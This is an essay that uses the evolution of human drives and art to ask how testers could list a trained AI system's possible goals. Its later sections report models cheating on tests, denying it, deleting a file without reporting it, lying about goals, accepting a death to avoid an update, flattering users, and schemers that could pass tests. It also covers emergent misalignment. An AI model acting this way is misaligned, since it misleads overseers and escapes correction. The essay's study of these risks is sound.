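If selection favoured a desire for status, status should have helped people reproduce. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, tested this where contraception had not yet weakened the link between status and reproduction, as it has in rich countries. They collected 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. They counted strength or size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as signs of status. Their measures of reproduction included births, surviving children, child deaths, and the number of wives or affairs a man had. They gave more weight to more precise results and allowed for how neighbouring or related peoples may resemble one another.

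The average association was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, so status accounted for less than 4 per cent of the differences between men. The same method gave 0.80 for male rank and mating in other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's summary lists 0.80 as an ordinary correlation, but their results use Fisher's Z, a transformed scale that can go above 1. The primate figure would be about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation, while the human figure hardly changes. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the primate figure covers only mating and the human one includes measures such as child survival.

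A forecaster who studied other primates would have correctly predicted the drive for status but would probably have overestimated how much rank affects human reproduction. Humans gang up on bullies more effectively than other primates do, and they often marry one partner at a time. In the monogamous societies, the link between status and surviving children was about a third weaker than in the polygynous ones.

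The association between men's status and their reproductive success was about the same for foragers (0.18), people who tend garden plots (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). It was 0.29 for herders, but that figure is based on only 15 results. Some anthropologists had suspected that status hardly mattered until farming, because many foragers share food and belittle anyone who gives orders. Foragers today are an imperfect guide to ancestral ones, and a healthy man may have both more influence and more children without either causing the other. The forecaster may still use this kind of evidence, because it concerns what status brought people, not how much they wanted it.

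### What people admire

Von Rueden and Jaeggi also found no significant difference between kinds of status. A wealthy man in one society gained about as much reproductive success as a good hunter in another. They quote the anthropologist William Irons, who suggested in 1979 that in most societies, success consists of doing whatever makes biological success probable. Selection was therefore more likely to favour a desire for whatever the neighbours respected than a desire to excel at a particular skill such as archery. This fits Rayo and Robson's model, in which wants are inborn and their details are learned locally.

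The desire for status can take on new objects without a new drive, as it has among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who hunt, fish and grow crops. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Tsimane men gain prestige through leadership, public speaking and hunting, and now also through skill at obtaining market goods and getting by in town.

People learn what to admire, so nobody could have listed in advance everything they would admire. Byrnes's designer Ev could not have foreseen which tattoos people would want. She would also have had trouble telling which tattoos were about status. D'Errico and Rigaud (2026), in *The Origins of Fashion*, distinguish fashion, meaning variation within a shared way of dressing or decorating the body, from signals of rank. The two often overlap, but a tattoo can also show which group someone belongs to.

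An experiment with pop songs suggests that a forecaster couldn't work out what people would admire even with plenty of information about their tastes. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) set up a website where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. In these worlds the popular songs became more popular, but they weren't always the same songs from one world to the next. One song came first in one world and 40th in another.

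Quality mattered somewhat, since the songs people liked best without seeing any numbers rarely did badly. But even someone who knew everybody's private taste could not have predicted the hits. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, newcomers copy whoever others already defer to, which should make it similarly hard to predict which people and skills a society will admire. The forecaster could have expected people to compete at things that some do visibly better than others. That description fits scholarship and video games, but it also fits countless pursuits that never caught on.

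### How old art is

Art is a different problem, because people made it long before they had modern technology. Nature Asia's *Earliest known rock art from Indonesia* (2026) reports that a hand stencil in a cave in southeast Sulawesi is at least 67,800 years old. Someone pressed a hand to the wall and probably sprayed mouthfuls of ochre and water over it. Archaeologists dated the mineral crust that later grew over the pigment, so the stencil could be older.

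Smithsonian magazine's *Can You See the Faded Outline of a Hand?* reports that the previous record was a Neanderthal stencil in Spain, at least 66,700 years old. Somebody seems to have narrowed the fingers of the Sulawesi hand into points, which one of its discoverers considers a sign of imagination. The archaeologist Paul Pettitt thinks this reads too much into the shape, and points out that Neanderthals altered their stencils too. Nobody is certain which species made the Sulawesi stencil.

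Other kinds of art are older than any known cave painting:

| Find | Approximate age in years |
|---|---|
| Bone flutes | 40,000 |
| Painted scene of human-like figures and a pig, Sulawesi | 51,200 |
| Hand stencil, Sulawesi | 67,800 |
| Criss-cross ochre drawing on a stone flake, South Africa | 73,000 |
| Paint-making kit in two abalone shells, South Africa | 100,000 |
| Shell beads, northwest Africa | 142,000 |
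| Ground-up ochre, Africa and Europe | 400,000 |

The pig scene is the earliest known picture of anything recognisable other than a hand, according to *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago*. The drawing described in *An abstract drawing from the 73,000-year-old levels* (2018) comes from the same cave as the paint kit, which its excavators discuss in The Conversation. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* gives the beads' date, although d'Errico and Rigaud put the first ornaments nearer 160,000 years ago. They accept that people may have used the earliest ochre as sunscreen, glue or insect repellent. Later, some people heated yellow ochre to turn it red, which suggests they cared about the colour.

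These dates show that art, unlike ice cream, was not a late surprise. Ev would already have found her test humans mixing paint 100,000 years ago. Art could have surprised only a forecaster working before people first decorated themselves, probably more than 140,000 years ago. Song and dance may be far older, but they leave no trace. So selection had plenty of time to shape a taste for art, though we can't tell from the dates whether it did.

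### Songs around the world

Nearly all tests of ideas about the origin of art concern music. Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, searched a database of anthropologists' writings on 315 societies. The texts describe music in 309 of them, and other documents show that the remaining six have it too.

They then coded 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies. The performances differed mainly in how formal, lively and religious they were. They varied about six times as much within a society as between societies, so one society's lullabies and ceremonial songs usually differ more from each other than its singing as a whole differs from another society's. These three features captured only about 27 per cent of the variation, so the comparison leaves out a lot of detail. In recordings from many societies, the sound of a song also helped predict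 whether people used it for dancing, healing, love or soothing a baby.

Some tastes in music do vary. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* gives the example of consonant, or smooth-sounding, chords, which Western listeners prefer to dissonant ones. Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) found that the Tsimane rated both kinds as equally pleasant. A forecaster who had somehow predicted music might therefore have guessed on what occasions people would sing, but not what would sound good to them.

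### What music might be for

In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". People evolved tastes for fat and sugar, not for cheesecake itself, which cooks invented to satisfy both tastes at once. In Pinker's view, music is likewise a by-product that gives pleasure by engaging abilities people have for other reasons, such as following the pitch of a voice, telling one source of sound from another and reacting to emotional cries.

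*Origins of music in credible signaling* (Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues, 2021) gives six reasons to doubt this. Song has evolved several times in other animals. Human music is universal, has a complex structure and is at least 40,000 years old. Newborn babies respond to rhythm and melody. Parts of the brain seem to specialise in music, and some people are tone-deaf without having other problems. Mehr and colleagues don't think any one of these reasons settles the matter, but they argue that the six together justify looking for another explanation.

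Most of these facts also fit Pinker's account. If music stimulates abilities that are universal, ancient and present in babies, we would expect music to be universal and ancient and to appeal to babies. Specialised brain areas aren't decisive either. Writing is far too recent for selection to have built a reading organ, yet practised readers have a brain area that specialises in written words, and dyslexia can impair reading while leaving most other abilities intact. Harrison and Seale (2021), in *Against unitary theories of music evolution*, also think that supporters of the newer theories dismiss by-product explanations too quickly, and they doubt that music has a single explanation.

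Darwin thought that music began as courtship, as in songbirds, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived the idea in 2000. Miller counted thousands of jazz albums, rock albums and classical works, and found that men had produced about ten times as many as women, with a peak at around age 30. The pattern fits the idea that young men make music to attract women, but men also had far more opportunity to record and publish. Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2015) tested the idea more directly with nearly 11,000 Swedish twins. Musical people mostly did not have more sexual partners or children than others, and some of the associations were negative. This result does little to support the theory, although contraception and modern careers could have hidden an advantage that musical people once had.

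Tooby and Cosmides proposed in 2001 that people enjoy art because it once helped train their minds. A young animal that play-fights learns to fight at little risk, and a child who listens to a story about betrayal may learn something about it without being betrayed. Their best evidence is that children everywhere pretend without being taught, and that people get absorbed in stories they know to be false. The computer experiment with food in boxes gives the idea some theoretical support, since the simulated animal did better when it practised on empty boxes first. But the theory explains fiction better than it explains hand stencils, and it is hard to test because almost any pleasant experience might train something.

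Other researchers emphasise that people make music together. Apes maintain friendships by grooming, which takes a lot of time and works on one partner at a time. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that when human groups grew too large for this, singing and laughter took over, since many people can join in at once. Patrick Savage and colleagues (2021) think that people first invented music as a way to bond, and that selection then favoured those who were good at it. In many experiments, people who had just sung or moved in time with others cooperated more than people who had done something else. Group singing makes up about two thirds of the songs in two worldwide collections, according to *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context*.

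Mehr and colleagues object that if living in larger groups was useful but stressful, selection could have made it less stressful. They think music evolved because it gives listeners information that is hard to fake. A large group that drums and sings in perfect time must have practised together, so rivals and possible allies can judge how strong and united it is. A mother who sings to her baby shows that she is attending to it, because she can't easily sing to it and talk to someone else at the same time. The figures on group singing fit this theory and the social bonding theory equally well, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

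More unusual evidence about singing to babies comes from Prader–Willi syndrome, in which certain genes that normally work only when inherited from the father are missing or inactive. The father's genes benefit if a child demands more attention than suits the mother, because she may have her next child with another man. People with the syndrome should therefore be easier to satisfy, and a song might calm them more. In 2017 Samuel Mehr, Jennifer Kotler and colleagues played music to 39 people with the syndrome, and their heart rates fell more than other people's did. The study was small and the reasoning is indirect, but the cheesecake account gives no reason to expect this result.

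### Peacocks and a line of resting points

If Miller is right that music began as courtship, the forecaster would have had to predict what ancestral humans would find attractive in a mate. One well-known theory implies that she often couldn't have done so.

The peacock's train makes it easier for predators to catch him, but peahens seem to like it. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained how such a preference could strengthen itself, a process biologists call runaway selection. If some peahens happen to like long trains and choose mates accordingly, their sons tend to inherit long trains and their daughters tend to inherit the liking, so genes for both end up in the same families. If long-trained males then get more mates, the genes for liking long trains spread along with the genes for having them, and long trains become an even greater advantage.

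Russell Lande worked out the mathematics in 1981. He assumed that males contribute only sperm and that females lose nothing by being choosy. Let *z* be the average length of the train, θ the length that is best for survival, and *y* the average strength of the females' preference for longer trains. A further number, ω², is large if males can survive with a train far from the best length and small if they can't. In one version of the model, the population stops changing when

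*y* = (*z* − θ) / ω².

At that point, the mates a male would gain with a slightly longer train exactly make up for the extra danger. But a single equation in two unknowns, *y* and *z*, describes a line, and the population can settle anywhere on it.

In an invented example, the best train length for survival is 100 centimetres and ω² is 400. If females have no preference, trains stay at 100 centimetres. If each extra centimetre makes a male about 5 per cent more attractive (*y* = 0.05), trains settle at 120 centimetres, and if the preference is twice as strong, they settle at 140. Females could equally well prefer short trains, and with *y* = −0.05 trains settle at 80 centimetres. Where the population ends up depends on where it started and on chance. If the genes for trains and preferences are linked strongly enough, the population never settles, and trains keep getting longer or shorter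 until something outside the model stops them.

Even a forecaster who understood this model and knew exactly how dangerous each length of train was could not have predicted what peahens would like. Real animals show similar differences. Albert Uy and Gerald Borgia (2000) compared two populations of the Vogelkop bowerbird in New Guinea, whose males build structures of sticks to attract females. Males in one population build huts and decorate them with colourful objects, while males in the other build towers and decorate them with drab ones. The females' preferences differ in the same way, although the two populations are genetically very similar.

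The line of resting points depends on Lande's assumption that being choosy doesn't reduce the number of offspring a female has. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee (1991) showed that if it does, even slightly, the line disappears and a single resting point remains. The outcome is then predictable in principle, although a forecaster would need to know the size of the reduction and how mutations tend to alter the train. Many biologists also think that females prefer ornaments that only healthy males can grow, which would at least rule out ornaments that are easy to grow. Marion Petrie (1994) found that the chicks of peacocks with more elaborate trains grew and survived better. However, Mariko Takahashi and colleagues (2008) watched a population in Japan for seven years and found no sign that peahens preferred elaborate trains. Biologists disagree about this even though they can watch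 peahens choose, so someone trying to predict human courtship before it evolved would have had little chance of predicting music.

### Was there a drive to miss?

Music might have been predictable even though researchers still disagree about what it is for. Researchers have a few flutes and some bones to work from, whereas the forecaster would know how ancestral groups treated their neighbours, how people chose mates and how often mothers had to put their babies down. She might also have predicted music correctly for the wrong reason, for example by expecting people to sing together in order to bond when they really did it to impress their rivals.

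How badly she would have failed if she had left music out depends on which explanation is correct:

| Origin of music | What she would have failed to predict | What she would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | No drive, only a new way to satisfy existing ones | Which sounds affect human hearing and emotions |
| Courtship display | What people find attractive in a mate | Which display people would happen to prefer |
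| Practice for the mind | A drive to enjoy pretending and patterns | Which skills a growing brain has to rehearse |
| Social bonding | A pleasure in singing and moving together | That groups would become too large for grooming |
| Credible signal | Drives to make and listen to rhythm and song | How groups judged one another and how babies competed for attention |

If Pinker is right, music doesn't count against the view that the main drives were predictable, because there was no separate drive to predict. The forecaster would have missed music as she missed ice cream, though she might have guessed that animals with such good control of their voices would make sounds they enjoyed. If Mehr and colleagues are right, she could have listed all the familiar drives, such as hunger, lust, parental love and the desire for status, and still missed one that exists in every known society. Neither Kenrick's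 seven motives nor Aunger's fifteen include a drive for music, even though both groups of psychologists knew that people sing.

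## What the human case implies for listing a trained system's possible goals

A forecaster who left music off her list of human drives would have hurt no one, but testers who overlook one of an AI system's goals could do real harm, because a developer may release the system based on their tests. The testers might write a candidate list, meaning a list of proxy goals that the system could have picked up in training, and check the system for each one. The forecaster's record with humans gives some idea of what they would miss and which other tests might help.

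### Where a list of human drives would have failed

If the forecaster had listed sweet and fatty food, sex, care for infants, safety, company, status and exploration as things people would want, each item would have been correct. But anyone who used the list to predict modern life would still have gone wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different kind of test.

The list might leave out a drive, as this one leaves out music, if music is a drive of its own. Tests for the listed drives would not reveal the omission. But testers who gave people food, safety and free time, and then watched them, would soon have heard singing. Watching takes a long time, and somebody has to notice that the behavior is odd, but nobody needs to have predicted it.

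OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company discovered a habit of its own models in roughly this way. After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked colleagues to include the word in a check of its verbal tics, and they found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. The company later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit then spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. The habit is harmless and barely counts as a goal, but it's hard to imagine a list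 of candidate goals that would have included it.

A listed drive can also be triggered by more things than the forecaster had in mind. Testers who offered people only fruit and honey would have confirmed that people like sugar, but wouldn't have learned that they also like the taste of saccharin. To find that out, they would have had to try many substances that don't nourish, including some picked almost at random, since even chemists found sweeteners by accident.

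For an AI system, this means testing it in many kinds of situation, including ones that involve other systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks autonomously. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a teammate get away with it, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Testers with cheating on their list could still have missed most of it if they had tested such agents one at a time.

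Contraception shows another way a list of drives can fall short. Sex was on the list, but contraception separated it from pregnancy. To discover this in advance, testers would have had to offer that option, for instance by giving a village a herb that reliably prevented conception. Asking the villagers what they wanted might not have been enough. In the post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores, yet disavowed cheating when asked.

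Instructions didn't help much either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) reproduces METR's results for several versions of a prompt. The cheating rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt and stayed there when METR added "Please do not cheat". It rose to 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Appetite drugs are the hardest case to test for. The forecaster was right about hunger, but some people now take drugs to reduce it because they would rather be thinner or healthier. Testers could have asked people which drives they would change if they could, but the answers might have changed once people had discussed it and seen their neighbours try it. AI systems may come to revise their motives too. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen expects these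 motives to keep changing while a system is in use, particularly if it gains a better memory, ways to exchange ideas with other systems and some control over its own learning. In that case, testers would have to keep testing the system after its release.

### How much a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows what testers can learn from a candidate list. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that a system has the goal its developers intended, a 30 per cent chance that it has one of the proxies on the list, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a goal nobody listed. Their tests catch 95 per cent of listed proxies and no unlisted goals, and never fail a system that has the intended goal. Out of 1,000 such systems, 715 would pass:

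| Goal | Before testing | Pass the tests | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | 600 | 600 | 84% |
| **Listed proxy** | 300 | 15 | 2% |
| **Unlisted** | 100 | 100 | 14% |

A system that passes the tests has a 16 per cent chance of having a wrong goal, down from 40 per cent before testing. But the chance that it has an unlisted goal rises from 10 to 14 per cent, because the tests removed many other systems and none with unlisted goals. Of the 115 remaining systems with wrong goals, 100 have unlisted ones, so making the existing tests more accurate would barely help.

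The result depends heavily on how complete the list is. If only 10 per cent of systems had a listed proxy and 30 per cent had an unlisted goal, passing the test would raise the chance that a system had the intended goal from 60 to only 66 per cent. Testers have no good way to estimate these shares, just as psychologists don't agree on how many motives humans have.

Assuming that the tests never catch an unlisted goal may also be too pessimistic. If they caught half of these goals, perhaps because testers also watched the system doing ordinary work, a system that passed would have a 90 per cent chance of having the intended goal. The chance that it had an unlisted goal would fall below the original 10 per cent once the tests caught about a third of them.

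Testers could estimate that figure by deliberately leaving some known problems off the list and checking whether they still find those problems. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does something related by planting detectable ways to cheat in computer tasks, so testers can check whether a warning in the prompt prevents only the cheats it describes or others too. The estimate would probably be too high, though, because somebody had to think of every planted cheat.

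The figures in the table also apply to the first system that passes if developers throw away each system that fails and train a new one from scratch, with the same chances as before. But developers are more likely to retrain the system that failed. Suppose they retrain the 285 systems that failed, and half of these acquire the intended goal while the other half only learn to behave well during tests. All 1,000 systems then pass, and about 26 per cent of them have a wrong goal, compared with 16 per cent in the table. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) warn of this danger in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They think training against close variants of the tests has already made one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, somewhat more likely to notice when someone is testing it.

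The example also gives every system exactly one goal, whereas humans have many. A system might mostly want to follow instructions but also have a weak desire for something else, which affects its behavior only once it has more options. The developers could correctly identify the main goal from the tests and still learn little about what the system would do with those options.

### Were flattery and cheating foreseen?

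Current AI systems provide some evidence on whether people can list a system's proxies in advance. Chatbots flatter their users, and agents find ways to pass tests without doing the work. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that models learn to do whatever earns a thumbs-up instead of what is good for people, "just as theory has predicted for decades". They reason that people rate answers during training, and the same ratings would reward both a system that helps people and one that makes people say it is helping. They think this training left models with an impulse to flatter, much like the squirrel's urge to hide nuts.

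Researchers published predictions of this kind before language models became widely used. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that turns off its own vision so that it can't see any mess. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra warned that future systems might be "sycophants" that single-mindedly pursue human approval. Economists have known since the 1970s that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

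But by 2021, people had already seen simpler programs do such things. Rogero recalls examples that DeepMind researchers collected in 2020. In one, a program steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles picking up bonuses instead of finishing the race. In another, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that it appeared to a human judge to have grabbed the ball. Like Belrose's anthropologist, anyone who expected language models to do the same was predicting only that existing behaviour would continue.

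These predictions also covered only a general kind of behaviour, much as the aliens could predict a food craving but not the particular dessert that would satisfy it. Nobody seems to have foreseen that a chatbot would encourage a user's delusions for hours, even though it could explain, when asked, why that was harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know what drives this behaviour, but think it is probably a mix of factors "too peculiar and complicated for any of us to guess at today".

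Knowing the training data can make a forecast more specific. Rogero describes a study of models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the models learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Someone who had compared the hospitals' pneumonia rates could have listed that shortcut in advance, but thinking about lungs would not have been enough.

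### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond flattery. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of their supplement, they give six examples that they think look just like what one would expect from systems with "alien drives":

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware.
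- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic designed, nine out of ten models were willing to let a person die to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked its way past tests of its code. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then did it again where it was harder to spot.
- Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
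- Chatbots fed users' delusions, some of which ended in psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all six of these things. Hitler was human, and people flatter, cheat and blackmail. They argue that the examples fit a theory of "human drives" better, and that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares explain such cases only afterwards. They say the two didn't anticipate language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly.

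The complaint about timing is fair, but it applies to both theories. "Alien drives" would fit almost any strange behaviour, and humans have done so many things that "human drives" would fit nearly all the rest. Neither side named these six cases in advance, so they provide little evidence for one theory over the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give less humanlike examples on the same page, which the reply mostly doesn't discuss. Language models left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models judge delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while playing Minecraft, kept walling people into a small box to protect them from threats. If Barnett and colleagues are right, testers could start with a list of human vices, which would have covered all six main examples but not the Minecraft box or the goblins.

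Whether a system's motives are reliable may matter more than whether they are alien. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that systems with alien motives might still behave well enough in practice, even in situations unlike their training. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to keep systems smarter than humans from seizing power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it.

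### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a narrow set of 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators, recommend crimes and tell users to electrocute themselves, in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Testers listing the model's possible goals beforehand might have included writing unsafe code, and perhaps deceiving programmers, but most would have missed this broader change.

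*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 preregistered questions. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model therefore seemed to be learning about the kind of character who would give a user flawed code without warning.

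Other researchers have since found the effect in many models and with many kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27 to 35 per cent of the time. Data that aren't harmful can also produce the effect. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time, and one trained on toilet humour did so 4.5 per cent of the time.

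Nadaf looked for the cause inside a model with 14 billion parameters and found a pattern of activity, present before any harmful training, that differs between a reckless speaker and a careful one. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally led to misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. When Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers, but it also failed to learn the bad advice. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. So a forecaster who had studied this model closely might have suspected that a narrow lesson in recklessness would affect its behaviour more widely. But Nadaf examined only one model, and its written answers didn't show the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. The versions trained on the security-course material were, if anything, slightly worse than those trained on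 plain insecure code.

Researchers can now partly predict which questions will bring out the bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning. These recordings accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions became after fine-tuning. The researchers needed the fine-tuned model's answers to some questions to predict the others, so this isn't quite a forecast.

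Even a correct prediction of how often a model will misbehave can leave out which kinds of bad behaviour it will show. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. They also note that researchers still disagree about why narrow training affects behaviour so widely.

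If bad traits tend to appear together, a system with an unlisted goal might also show some bad behaviour that is on the list, so the tests would catch more unlisted goals than the worked example allows for. But developers can accidentally lose this advantage. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it, so that the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when something in the conversation resembles its harmful training data.

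Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that good traits arriving together would be very reassuring either. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they argue that a language model switches easily between characters, and that what matters is what determines which one it plays. Nadaf's experiment partly supports this, since the same model could produce both the careful speaker and the reckless one. It also shows that researchers can sometimes find and change part of what determines the character.

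### Deriving a list from how training works

Most candidate lists come from brainstorming. *What goals will AIs have?*, for example, includes a distorted version of the intended goals, a desire for reward, proxies for reward, and things like power and knowledge that help with almost any aim. It also sensibly includes an entry for "other goals", though nobody can write a test for that entry.

Mallen and Shlegeris try to derive the entries from a principle that would be familiar to a biologist. They expect a motive to gain influence over a system's behaviour if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. Take a coding system that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from another model. Its actions affect the tests and the score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which motives still influence the system when people start using it. To judge a possible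 motive, one asks where its object lies on this chain and whether a system pursuing it would end up doing what training rewards. Three kinds of motive do as well as possible:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The system wants reward, or wants to keep its influence, for its own sake.
- **Scheming.** The system wants something that it can get only later, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it.
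- **A kludge.** The system has a mixture of narrower motives, such as getting tests to pass and pleasing the scorer, which together produce the behaviour that earns the most reward.

The intended motive, such as following instructions, gets less reward than these motives whenever a system could score higher by disobeying. Mallen and Shlegeris don't rule it out, though. Training rarely brings a system to the highest possible reward, and current models still behave much as they learned to from human writing. Some cheats are never reinforced because the system never tries them.

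Humans are clearly kludges, but that is weak evidence that AI systems will be too. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness to pursue, whereas a language model has read about reward and deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one way training could select against a kludge. When training presents an unfamiliar task, a system with no suitable habit can still do well if it works out what will earn reward and wants that, so training strengthens this more general motive. But if developers use only a few types of reward, a separate motive for each may be enough.

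The model is most useful for judging which tests would work. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that wants only reward will accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A competent schemer or a system that wants to keep its influence has a reason to refuse. These tests could therefore remove the simplest reward-seekers and leave the more careful systems in place.

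A system can therefore have a goal that is on the list and still pass the tests. Suppose that 100 of the 300 systems with listed proxies in the worked example are schemers, and that the tests catch only a fifth of those 100. A system that passes would then have a 76 per cent chance of having the intended goal, instead of 84 per cent.

The category of kludges is so broad that much of the original problem returns. Mallen and Shlegeris say that how a kludge behaves in use depends heavily on which motives it contains, and their principle doesn't determine which motives those are. But it rules out motives that would have greatly reduced the system's reward, much as a forecaster could have ruled out humans disliking all food.

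Mallen has since stressed what the model omits. A system may change its motives by thinking about them, and Mallen allows that this could turn out to be the main influence. The model also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want. The order in which a system learns things can also matter. For example, a system that gets caught at a crude cheat early in training may never try the subtler version that would have worked.

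### How much do agents cheat?

Cheating on tests should now be on every list of candidate goals. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found it in all of its capability evaluations, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. But testers can't infer from this how often a particular agent will cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures that for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests launched in December 2026.

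The cheating test has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary it should respect, or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The tracker gives some of the rates below, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports the others:

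| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and rates range from 8 to 63 per cent among Google DeepMind's models alone. Nobody could have worked out these figures from the general argument that training on test scores encourages cheating. The forecaster had the same trouble with the strength of human drives, but AI testers can run the system and count how often it cheats. They can't assume that one model's rate will hold for the next. According to Rogero, studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more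 or less often.

The rates also don't show why an agent cheats. Mallen points out that two systems could cheat equally often for different reasons. A system that cheats to get reward might find new and more dangerous ways to do so as its abilities grow, while one that cheats out of a few narrow habits would probably not carry them over into an unfamiliar plan.

Researchers have begun to test why a model behaves as it does. In a 2026 experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of OpenAI's model o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers would prefer and what the program grading its work would reward. They then gave it tasks in which the human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training went on.
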